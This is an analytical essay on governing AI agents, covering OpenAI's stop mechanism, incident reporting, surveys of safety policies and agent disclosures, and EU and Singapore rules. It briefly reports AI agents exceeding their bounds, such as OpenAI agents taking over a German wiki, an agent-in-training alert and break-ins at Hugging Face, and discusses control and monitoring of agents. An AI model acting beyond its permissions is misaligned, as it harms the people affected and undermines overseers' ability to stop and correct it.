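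Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well OpenAI follows its own rules for internal use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot "appears much more restrictive", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even limited access helps, because the public must otherwise rely almost entirely on OpenAI's own account.

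### Stopping an agent

In most frontier safety policies, stopping means halting a model's development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes commitments to do this when a model gains dangerous abilities before the developer has the right safeguards. Such a commitment can keep a company from training a stronger model, but it does not provide a way to interrupt an agent that is already running.

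OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes the company's central system for tracking all research work that involves model output. The system can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system itself fails. Researchers don't have to build a stop button into each experiment, which is an advantage when a company runs many.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the work, so the time limits for alerts and reviews matter at least as much. OpenAI has accepted at least one long interruption, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated an alert about an agent in training.

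Control Room covers OpenAI's research, not its customers' agents. If the hospital group's agent starts changing prescriptions incorrectly, the hospitals need their own way to stop it. The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI's response teams to containing safety incidents, but it sets no time limit and does not explain when they would intervene in a customer's agent.

### Reporting incidents

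The Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to keep a plan for safety incidents. The company may learn of one from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff assess how serious it is, contain it if necessary and look for the cause. They then check whether any law requires a report, or whether there is another reason to tell someone outside the company.

OpenAI's rules for publishing incidents go further in one respect, since they cover failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm. The company investigates these failures and discloses them when this is "possible and appropriate", according to 日本時事新聞. If staff disagree about publication, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, decides. OpenAI also promises to look for misalignment incidents without waiting for an employee to raise one. This partly fills the gap that OpenAI complained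 of in September, when it had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. But "appropriate" leaves the company a lot of discretion, and publishing an incident is not the same as reporting it to the AI Office.

Anthropic gives its staff a different kind of channel, for reporting possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since early 2026, they have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The channel could reveal an internal agent that the company had failed to assess. It might not reveal harm done by an agent that Anthropic had assessed properly, because such harm need not involve a breach of the policy.

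According to Samadi, Google DeepMind's framework provides for sharing information with government authorities when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A small accident with an agent might not meet that standard, even if other developers could learn a lot from the details.

### The promised rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring together the safeguards for training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing framework to rate Astra Critical.

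On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offered initial guidelines and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". It is unclear whether this would be the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document. Neither appears to have come out by early December 2026.

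OpenAI can reasonably test its monitoring before fixing the details in a policy, since the system is only a few months old and its cost varies so much. But while the rules exist only in posts, the company can weaken them without amending either framework. If OpenAI moved them into the Frontier Governance Framework, it would have to publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days, and Californian law would require it to follow the rules in the meantime.

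## What surveys of governance texts show about agents

Surveys of laws, company policies and product documents mostly find that agents get little attention. Few texts mention agents, few deal with what can go wrong when agents interact, and most developers publish little about the safety of the agents they sell. These findings don't show how many existing rules apply to agents.

The simplest way to survey a text is to search it for the word "agent". It takes more work to have a person or a language model read the text and judge whether it covers a topic. Some researchers also score how thoroughly it covers the topic. These methods can give very different results. Suppose a law requires companies to test any AI system that makes payments, but doesn't mention agents or explain how to do the tests. A search for "agent" would find nothing. A person or model reading the law would judge that it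 covers an agent that pays refunds, but would give it a low score for depth.

### Counting the word "agent"

The word "agent" does not appear in the AI Act, according to *Agents and the EU Act* (2026), a blog post by the cybersecurity company Netskope. The Act still covers agents as AI systems, and Netskope pointed out the word's absence to warn companies against assuming otherwise. Even critics such as Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that the Act applies to agents "in principle".

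The result also depends on which documents the search includes. Adding the Commission's transparency guidelines would turn up several passages on agents, but the legal duty would be the same.

WatersTechnology's *EU AI Act leaves agents in regulatory limbo* reports that the word "agent" is also missing from the standardisation request, in which the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the technical standards for the Act. This omission may have practical effects, because a committee could probably fulfil the request without discussing agents. Companies would then have a standard to follow but little help in applying it to an agent.

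Netskope's post also overcorrects by saying that any agent that creates or manipulates sensitive or personal information must meet the high-risk requirements. That would include an agent that updates customers' addresses, a use that is not on the Annex III list.

Searching for the word "agent" can also return false matches, such as the biological agents in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. In many laws, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, such as an insurance agent. Searching for "agentic" avoids these matches, but people disagree about what that word means. According to *Mind The Gap*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents. The European Commission notes that others sometimes use the term in a similar way. A text about a single agent might therefore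 never contain the word "agentic".

Nobody appears to have published a count of "agent" or "agentic" across a collection of laws or safety policies. The nearest equivalent is part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, for which researchers had a language model check about 1,000 documents for ten technical terms that define which AI systems a document covers, such as "compute threshold". They present the results in charts, without written findings. This kind of check can show that a term appears in a document, but not whether it has any effect there.

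### Definitions and dedicated frameworks

*Mind The Gap* compares how eleven texts define agentic AI. At least four do not define it separately: the AI Act, the AI principles of the OECD and the G7, and the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute. The G7 instead singles out "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". *Mind The Gap* objects that a small, older model with permission to change a database is more of an agent than the largest model used only to write text.

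That is a good objection to using a model's sophistication as a measure of agency, but the survey can't show how common such definitions are. Its texts were chosen partly because they directly address the definition of autonomous or agentic AI, so the sample probably overstates how common definitions are. The sample also mixes a binding law with voluntary guidance and an academic proposal.

The survey's standard for a correct definition is also debatable. It comes from six developers' documentation, and the survey treats departures from it as technical errors. For example, the UK's data protection regulator warns that an agent's purposes may be "too wide". *Mind The Gap* responds that the instructions and tools an agent receives strictly limit its purpose. But a company can give an agent vague instructions and far too many tools, which seems to be the regulator's concern.

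Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed academic work on governing AI agents. Their search returned more than 3,000 papers, which they narrowed to 21 by removing general work on AI, studies of drones and vehicles, and papers that had not been peer-reviewed. They label only one of the 21 as empirical. Most of the others are conceptual or legal, so this literature contains many proposals but very little evidence about which ones work.

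They also write that Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, released in January 2026, appears to be the only formal framework dedicated to agentic AI. This depends on what counts as a framework. Singapore's may be the only comprehensive one, but other public bodies have also written about agents by name. The sample in *Mind The Gap* includes guidance on using AI agents published by the government of New South Wales, Australia. Nannini and colleagues cite a February 2026 guide to agentic AI and data protection from Spain's data protection agency, and a warning from its Dutch counterpart about the security risks of agents such as OpenClaw.

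### The MIT and CSET map of governance documents

The largest survey covers AGORA, CSET's database of AI governance documents. In a 2025 pilot, the MIT group and CSET sorted more than 950 of its documents by the risks they cover. They first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the whole collection.

The three least covered topics were multi-agent risks, AI welfare and rights, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. The most covered were governance failure, security vulnerabilities and attacks, and lack of transparency.

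The researchers repeated the exercise in 2026 with more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). The current version of the map uses the collection as of 23 March. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's findings from about 1,000 documents again place multi-agent risks among the five least covered topics, this time with power centralisation and environmental harm. The agreement between the two rounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the documents were probably the same and the method was similar.

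The written findings rank the topics but don't include the number of documents that cover each one. Multi-agent risks rank near the bottom, but that could mean five documents cover them or fifty. A legislator would want to know the number when deciding whether the subject needs attention.

The classifications also call for caution because the model was tested on only six documents, and a topic that few documents cover probably came up rarely in that test, if at all. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the model recognises multi-agent risks. On another page of the *AI Governance Map*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model's understanding of "governance failure" was not good enough to support the finding that this was among the most covered topics. The group has evaluated the method's reliability but says that a systematic validation study is still under way. Its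 staff use spot checks in the meantime.

The bias the group identified makes the low ranking of multi-agent risks somewhat more believable. The model tends to overrate documents that contain the usual language of governance, so if it still found little about these risks, there probably isn't much. It could still have missed documents that describe the problem in other words, such as a text on pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high.

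The sample limits the finding more than the method does. AGORA consists mostly of English-language documents from the United States, and most of the documents in the survey are proposals by government bodies, mainly federal ones. A bill that never passed can count as much as the AI Act. The MIT group says the results should not be taken as representative of AI governance worldwide. They are especially weak evidence about Europe, where a single document, the Code of Practice, directs the largest developers to consider collusion and conflict between AI systems and may have more effect than dozens of unsuccessful bills.

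Multi-agent risks are also a much narrower subject than agents, because they arise from the way agents interact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". For example, one agent's mistake can spread to others that rely on its work. The shop's kettle agent works alone, so its mistaken refunds are not a multi-agent risk.

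The kettle agent's failures would fit better under other headings in the MIT list. A wrong refund is a lack of capability or robustness, and a customer who tricks the agent with hidden instructions is exploiting a security vulnerability. Both topics are among those that governance documents cover most. That coverage doesn't show that the documents deal thoroughly with the risks of single agents, because a document can cover robustness even if its rules were written only for credit-scoring software. The map has no separate category for whether a document's rules suit agents.

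### A scoring of 21 instruments

In 2026 an independent analyst scored 21 laws, declarations, voluntary frameworks and company policies against 29 kinds of risk. A text received 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement such as audits or penalties. The average across the 609 pairs of text and risk was 0.64. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight areas, 58% of the pairs of text and area scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3.

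This is a useful check on the idea that many governance documents mean many working rules. But many of the zeros are unsurprising. No one would expect a company's policy on biological weapons to cover unemployment, yet a zero there lowers the average as much as a real omission would.

The scoring also provides almost no information about how the instruments treat agents, because none of the 29 risks fits them. The analyst named autonomous agents as one of two emerging subjects that the list could not accommodate. The low average is therefore no evidence that the instruments neglect agents in particular. The omission may still suggest that people who make such lists tend to leave agents out, since even a detailed list from 2026 had no place for them.

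The reported scores for alignment and control are inconsistent, so they can't reliably rank the AI Act against company policies. The AI Act scored 1.3, while the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind each scored 2.3, which would suggest that the company policies cover this area more thoroughly. However, the analyst also reports that no company policy scored 3 on any single risk, and the average can't be 2.3 if every score was 2 or lower. The company policies may still score higher than the Act after a correction.

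### What developers publish about their agents

The best evidence about agents themselves comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, from its price to its safety tests. Of these, 12 are chat assistants with tools, 5 are agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents.

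To qualify, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, and change things on a computer. It also had to be available to the public, useful for general purposes, and either popular or made by a major company. Seven of the paper's authors filled in the information from public sources, and at least one other person checked each entry. They disagreed on 37 of 1,350 entries and settled those disagreements by discussion.

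Eight of the 45 entries for each agent concern safety, making 240 in total. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these. The share of empty safety entries was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. The table shows some of the omissions.

| Missing from the public record | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
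| Information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A default practice of telling people they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| An AI safety framework | 10 |
| Technical guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |
| A way to stop an agent that runs by itself | 4 |

Only four of the agents have their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies says two, but the main findings name all four.) For the rest, buyers can usually find at most a document about the underlying model. Nine of the 30 products have published capability scores, so some companies test their agents and choose to publish how well they work but not how safe they are.

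Greater independence does not seem to bring more disclosure, though two products can't establish a pattern. Once a user starts a task, Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries it out without pausing for approval, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to it. ChatGPT Agent, which asks for permission before sensitive steps such as making payments, has its own system card.

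An empty entry means that Staufer and colleagues found no public information about the agent itself, as distinct from its model. An agent built on a thoroughly tested model could therefore still have empty entries, and a developer may have tested its agent carefully without publishing the results. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four offered substantive comments.

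Nearly all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. This offers some support for rules that concentrate on models, because evaluators can learn something about many products by testing a few models. Staufer and colleagues caution that documents about the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions. Noam Kolt, a senior author of their paper, also co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, so the two papers' similar views on this point are not fully independent, though the figures do not depend on those views.

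The Index's figure on disclosure describes the market on 31 December 2025, seven months before the AI Act's duty to disclose took effect, and some of these agents may not be sold in the EU. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many providers are breaking the law, though it does show how much they had to change. Repeating the survey now would be a good test of whether the rule has worked.

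An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems available in 2024. Only 13 (19%) had a public safety policy, 5 had published their own safety evaluations, and 6 had reported evaluations by outsiders. In the 2025 edition, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a revision of the first rather than a repeat of it, half of the agents refer to a safety framework. The improvement is probably smaller than it seems, because the first edition included 18 academic projects, whereas the second selected for popular products and large companies, which are more likely to have such a framework.

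Both editions leave out many of the agents that matter most under the AI Act. Casper and colleagues note that many customer service agents did not meet their criteria, and the 2025 edition excludes agents designed for one field. Both editions would therefore leave out the kettle agent and the recruitment agent, although a business could build either on some of the platforms they include. An agent becomes high-risk mainly by having a specific purpose, so a sample of general-purpose agents can't show how well the makers of high-risk agents document their products.

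### Comparisons of twelve safety policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists nine elements they tend to share. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and plans for updating the policy. Eleven include security for model weights, and eight include conditions for halting development. None of the nine elements concerns an agent's permissions or a person's ability to stop an agent while it is running.

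METR's December 2025 list of common elements doesn't include rules for agents, which shows that such rules had not become a standard part of these policies by then. Individual policies could still contain them, because the list leaves out anything that only one or two companies do. The list also predates Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's revisions of their policies.

The number of policies that cover autonomy depends on what is counted. METR's summaries of the threats each policy addresses use the word "autonomous" or "autonomy" for four developers: Anthropic, Magic, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Including automated AI research, misalignment and loss of control raises the total to nine, leaving out only Meta, G42 and Cohere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) evidently counts broadly, since it lists "advanced autonomous behaviour" among the risks that most such policies focus on. Both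 totals are defensible, but quoting either without explaining the method could mislead readers.

The most detailed scoring of the policies is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management. They assessed the same twelve policies against 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. They scored each policy on each criterion from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%, if it could hardly be better, and then weighted the criteria by importance.

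Anthropic scored highest on the benchmark, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The benchmark holds a new industry to the standards of nuclear power, which may be unfair, and the researchers call it aspirational. But its strictness is not the only reason for the low scores. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, so a company at the median could triple its score by adopting what competitors already promise.

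The next table sets these scores beside the threats related to autonomy in METR's summaries.

| Developer | Threats related to autonomy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Autonomous AI research | 34% |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | 33% |
| G42 | None | 24% |
| Meta | None | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Automated AI research, misalignment | 20% |
| Microsoft | Advanced autonomy | 18% |
| Amazon | Automated AI research | 18% |
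| xAI | Loss of control | 16% |
| NVIDIA | None, but the level of autonomy affects a model's risk category | 16% |
| Magic | Automated AI research, self-replication | 11% |
| Naver | Loss of control | 10% |
| Cohere | None | 8% |

A high score doesn't mean that a policy deals with agents. G42 and Meta came third and fourth without including any of these threats, while Magic, which includes two of them, came tenth. Stelling and colleagues scored the quality of risk management in general, and Meta did well partly because it explains in detail how a catastrophe might happen. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, also covers companies' practices outside these documents, and it gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

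Coverage of known risks is the criterion most closely related to agents. OpenAI received the highest score for it, 63%, partly because it divides autonomy into separate risks such as long-range autonomy and self-replication. Stelling and colleagues describe these risks as "tracked", but OpenAI sets no thresholds for them. OpenAI might have scored lower under a more demanding criterion.

Cohere's policy illustrates the opposite problem. Cohere excludes autonomy and self-replication because, it says, research on how likely they are to cause harm is still immature. A search for the word "autonomy" might still count the policy as covering the subject. Unlike most of the others, Cohere is at least open about its decision. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left risks out.

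Two other results matter more for agents than the overall ranking. Stelling and colleagues describe the measures against loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped", since companies mostly describe research they hope to do. They also scored every company between 0% and 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. Agents can fail in ways no one has listed, as OpenAI discovered when its agents took over a German wiki. A company that tests only for weapons, hacking and automated research would have had little reason to look for such a failure.

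The scoring has limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They checked whether a policy describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could earn credit for a threshold that is far too high. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy ranked first, but the company has since replaced it, so the ranking is little evidence about the current policy. SaferAI also helped G42 write the policy that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

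A policy can also score well and have little effect if the company ignores it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising to share its evaluation results. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Vague wording may therefore protect a company in court, even though it lowers the company's score.

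Stelling and colleagues scored only the policies, so they would have given OpenAI no credit for the rules on agents in its recent blog posts. They excluded such documents, reasoning that a policy is a formal commitment while other publications may only describe what a company was doing at the time.

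## Whether agents need rules of their own

There is a fairly good case for a few extra duties aimed at what agents can do. The case for a separate legal category of "AI agent" is weaker, because it needs all four of these claims to be true:

1. Agents differ in kind from systems that only produce outputs for people to use.
2. The difference creates risks that existing duties miss.
3. Regulators cannot close the gap by interpreting the existing rules.
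4. Lawmakers can define an agent well enough to build a law on the definition.

### Whether agents differ in kind

*Mind The Gap* treats an agent's loop of planning and acting as a structural change. On this view, an agent differs in kind from a chatbot, no matter how closely a person supervises it.

That is right as engineering, but it doesn't show that the law should make the same distinction. A fixed script that pays refunds has no such loop but can lose just as much money. A program that only ranks job applicants can do more harm than the kettle agent if recruiters accept whatever it recommends. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) concludes that the risks of agents do not generally differ substantially from those of other AI systems. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA)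 wrote specifically for agents, also calls the risks "familiar".

With agents, more can follow from a mistake before anyone notices it. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent that manages supplies invents a stock figure, and later steps order far too much or too little. The difference is one of degree, but it can be large, and it gives lawmakers a reason to add some requirements for agents, such as a person's approval before irreversible steps.

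### Whether existing duties miss the risks

The best evidence for a gap comes from agents outside the high-risk tier. Hacker and Holweg imagine a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops worldwide. One bad update could disable millions of machines, but this use is not on the Annex III list, so the high-risk rules don't apply. Any duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's provider. If the agent runs on a small model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model, those duties may not apply either.

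They also imagine a "person evaluator", an agent that one company sells for hiring, university admissions and medical triage. Each of these uses would be high-risk, but every buyer would have to examine the same agent separately. Examining it once, at the company that sells it, would be more efficient, and this efficiency is also the main reason the Act regulates general-purpose models.

Hacker and Holweg object that new duties would largely duplicate existing ones. Most of an agent's abilities come from its model, whose provider must already manage the most serious risks. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027, will require manufacturers to secure digital products, which can include agents. The EU's NIS 2 directive covers cybersecurity in essential services, and victims can seek compensation under liability law. Nannini and colleagues count eight EU instruments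 that providers of agents may have to consider alongside the AI Act. More duties would burden the many small companies that build agents on models they buy from others.

The objection is convincing for hacking but much less so for mistakes an agent makes within its permissions. A coding agent can delete the wrong customer records without any security breach. Liability law gives the agent's maker a reason to be careful, but doesn't require an approval step or a way to stop the agent. The second claim therefore holds for some agents outside the high-risk tier. Lawmakers could deal with those agents by changing the tier or adding a duty, without creating a category for all agents.

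### Whether interpretation can close the gap

In April 2026, Hacker and Holweg argued that an agent that emails a restaurant need not disclose that it is AI, because the person reading the email does not interact directly with the system. Three months later, in its transparency guidelines, the Commission interpreted the disclosure duty more broadly, to include agents that make bookings and handle correspondence. The Commission thus clarified an important duty for agents without amending the Act.

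This is a good reason to try interpretation before legislation, but guidelines do not bind courts, and a court could still prefer Hacker and Holweg's reading.

There are also gaps that no guideline can close. The Act does not list deleting a database as a high-risk use, and no reasonable interpretation will make it one. Only lawmakers, not the Commission, can impose duties on companies that the Act leaves out. For example, according to Hacker and Holweg, lawmakers removed providers of general-purpose models during the final negotiations from the companies that must help a deployer who turns a system into a high-risk one.

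### Whether anyone can define an agent

*Mind The Gap* defines an agentic system as one that pursues goals by perceiving its context, planning and taking several steps with tools, "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set". Such a system also adapts to human feedback and operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails".

This definition has two problems as a legal test. It depends on the word "minimal", which is a matter of degree, although *Mind The Gap* objects to treating autonomy as a scale. It would also arguably exclude an agent with no guardrails, which is the kind that most needs rules.

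A company could also avoid a category defined by how much humans are involved. If the law covered only agents that work without approval, the shop could have a clerk click "confirm" on every refund without reading it. A definition based on how agents are designed today would be harder to avoid but might soon be out of date. Developers already combine several models and agents in one product, and it isn't obvious whether the law should count such a product as one agent or several.

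Raji and Bashir compare the confusion over "agentic AI" to the legal scholar Daniel Solove's description of privacy as "a concept in disarray". The comparison is encouraging, because countries have passed many privacy laws without agreeing on what privacy is. They regulated narrower things, such as the handling of personal data.

Lawmakers could treat agents in the same way, by imposing a duty on any AI system that can spend money, delete records or send messages to outsiders without a person's approval. Companies could still argue about what counts as approval, but they could not avoid the duty by calling the product an assistant. The duty would not cover ordinary payment software, because it would apply only to AI systems as the Act defines them. The fourth claim is therefore doubtful, but rules for agents do not depend on it.

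### What each remedy would fix

Most of the remedies under discussion would improve duties or their enforcement, and only some would extend the law to agents that are now largely unregulated by it.

| Remedy | Main change | Gap it would close |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and standards under the present Act | Companies learn what existing duties mean for agents | Missing explanation, and some poor fit |
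| Hacker and Holweg's amendments | Fixed reviews of high-risk agents, and clearer duties when someone repurposes an agent | Poor fit, and some doubts about coverage |
| A category of "GPAI agents" | Whoever assembles a widely used agent has duties like a model provider's | Missing name, and missing duties for agent builders |
| Continuous monitoring by institutions | Regulators see how agents behave in use | Weak enforcement, and some poor fit |
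| Rules graded by autonomy | More independent agents face stricter duties | Poor fit, and missing duties if the rules apply outside the high-risk tier |

### Guidance and standards

Issuing guidance is the easiest remedy, and much needs explaining. Nannini and colleagues found that the January 2026 working drafts of the Act's technical standards only partly address four problems: cybersecurity, human oversight, drift in an agent's behaviour, and transparency when several companies contribute to a chain of actions.

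A standard could start with what Nannini and colleagues consider the provider's basic task, a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This inventory would fit on a page for the kettle agent, but it might be very hard to finish for an office assistant with access to every program on a computer. The provider would learn something about the risk from that difficulty.

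The Code of Practice needs similar work. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that it acknowledges that interactions between agents can cause harm but doesn't explain how to reduce that harm or whether model providers are responsible for it.

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have announced guidelines, a standard or a strategy devoted to agents. The closest it has come is to discuss agents in its transparency guidelines and its draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Hacker and Holweg think the EU should, at a minimum, address agents explicitly in future guidelines and standards.

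### The layer that coordinates agents

Many products use several specialised agents controlled by another program, often itself an agent. This program divides the task among them, keeps a shared memory and settles conflicts between their results. It can also pause the work until a person approves the next step. Engineers call this orchestration, and Hacker and Holweg want a "fundamental shift in oversight" towards it.

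If one recruitment agent misreads a CV and a second ranks the applicant based on that mistake, a check on the ranking agent alone may find nothing wrong. The program that coordinates them handles both steps, so it is a good place to keep logs, require approval and stop the work.

However, none of Hacker and Holweg's three proposals for the AI Act is specifically about this layer:

- Rules or guidance should set minimum intervals for human review of autonomous agents in high-risk uses, and specify what the reviewers must check and record.
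- The Act should make clear that a deployer becomes a provider by giving a general-purpose agent a high-risk use in a regulated field such as medicine.
- Providers of general-purpose models should have to help deployers who become providers in this way.

The second proposal addresses the possibility that a doctor who uses a general-purpose agent to diagnose patients could argue that the use is not high-risk. The doctor could argue this because whether software counts as a medical device usually depends on what its manufacturer intended. Hacker and Holweg think the Act already makes the doctor a provider, but they want lawmakers to say so. The third proposal is necessary because the doctor could not otherwise meet a provider's duties, such as those concerning the data another company used to train the model.

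They also consider a larger change, a new category of "GPAI agents" for agents that other companies build into many products. The company that assembled such an agent would have duties like a model provider's, adapted to risks such as unsafe use of tools. They find "no major urgency" for this and call the idea "more theoretical than empirically grounded", though they expect the case for it to strengthen as agents depend less on any single model.

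They wrote this before the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere became public. Those incidents make agents look more dangerous, but they involved the largest developers' own models, which the rules on systemic risk already cover, at least after the models go on sale. So the incidents are weak evidence for new duties on companies that build agents from other companies' models.

Overseeing the coordinating program works best when one company controls it. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* distinguishes this situation from one in which agents from different organisations interact. When factories' agents buy electricity from power stations' agents, there may be no coordinating program to inspect.

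Hacker and Holweg's most agent-specific proposals concern contracts. They want EU law to list deals that agents may not make alone, possibly including those above €1 million. They also suggest a "traffic light" label that shows people, and other agents, what an agent is authorized to agree to.

Their example is Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. They argue that if a label had shown that the chatbot could sell tickets but not grant discounts, any discount it promised would have been void. Such a label would make companies' risks more predictable, but here it would have left the customer to pay for the airline's mistake, so it would be fairer between businesses than between a business and a consumer.

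### Monitoring agents in use

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the EU's problem is mainly one of "regulatory fit". They criticise the Act for focusing on a fixed product, although an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings can change after assessment.

One alternative is to regulate the developer, as California and New York do for frontier AI. This avoids some of the difficulty of classifying each product. But the two states' laws apply only to large developers, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that a small company can also build or deploy a very capable agent.

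They would prefer regulators to continuously monitor how agents behave in practice. As a start, the AI Office or another central body could pool the information that companies already have to collect under the Act. If three hospitals reported similar faults in agents from different suppliers, that body might notice a pattern that no single supplier could see. They also suggest looking to contract, tort and financial law, which already govern many of the settings where agents work.

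They do not specify how much regulators should see. Constant access to agents' logs would expose customers' emails and job applications, and most of the logs would be of no use to regulators. Regular reports on failures, with access to the logs after a serious one, would be easier to justify.

Even that would need more staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code proposed 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit, more than twice as many as it has. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that senior technical staff at the Office earn $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. They also point out that METR has 30 people working almost entirely on the agentic risks of frontier models, while the AI Office has far broader responsibilities.

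More staff and better information would improve enforcement without any new law, but they would do little about a coding agent outside the high-risk tier. Even if a regulator learns that such an agent has deleted a database, it may find that the agent's maker has broken no rule.

### Rules graded by autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would describe an agent's behavior using their five levels of autonomy. They intend the certificates to help developers assess risks and combine agents safely. A legislator could go further and attach stricter duties to each higher level.

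Stricter rules for more autonomous agents would tie the law to independence from people, which causes most of the difficulty with human oversight. But autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger. For example, an agent that runs all day on its own with only a calculator would face stricter rules than one that changes prescriptions and asks a tired nurse to approve each change.

The levels would also need redrafting before they could serve as law. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as a person or another AI, so an agent could count as closely supervised if a second agent approved every step. *Mind The Gap* adds that a rule covering only Levels 4 and 5 would create a safe harbour for Level 3 agents, which already plan and carry out several steps with tools. Any threshold has this effect to some extent, but it matters more here because a developer can lower an agent's level by changing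 a setting.

A better scheme would combine an agent's autonomy with its permissions, and would apply to individual actions. The same agent could then look up orders freely but need approval to issue a large refund.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework takes roughly this approach. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. As Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

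IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but describes agents as usually having "some degree of independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" over several steps towards a user's goal. Such a loose description would cause trouble in a law with fines, but it does little harm in voluntary guidance, where no one has to prove whether a product is an agent.

Under the framework, organisations should limit the risks in advance, make particular people accountable, use technical controls, and prepare users to take responsibility. It treats an agent's autonomy separately from its "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions let it do.

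A shop that followed the framework would first ask how much harm a wrong refund could do and whether anyone could reverse it. It would give the kettle agent only the tools it needs, and enforce the refund limit in the payment system instead of relying on a written instruction. Larger refunds would need a clerk's approval, and the system would refuse them if no clerk was available. The shop would also track how often and how quickly the clerk approves refunds, since very few refusals or very fast answers may mean that nobody is checking them carefully.

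In one of the case studies, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was practical. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. This division is sensible, but the case study gives no error rates, so it is not evidence that the method prevents accidents.

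IMDA can also revise the framework quickly. Version 1.5 came out four months after the first version and added coverage of risks from groups of agents and more advice on preventing careless approvals. The EU took about eight months to pass the Digital Omnibus, even with a deadline approaching. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the government's launch announcement, calls the framework a "living document" and says IMDA is developing guidelines for testing agents.

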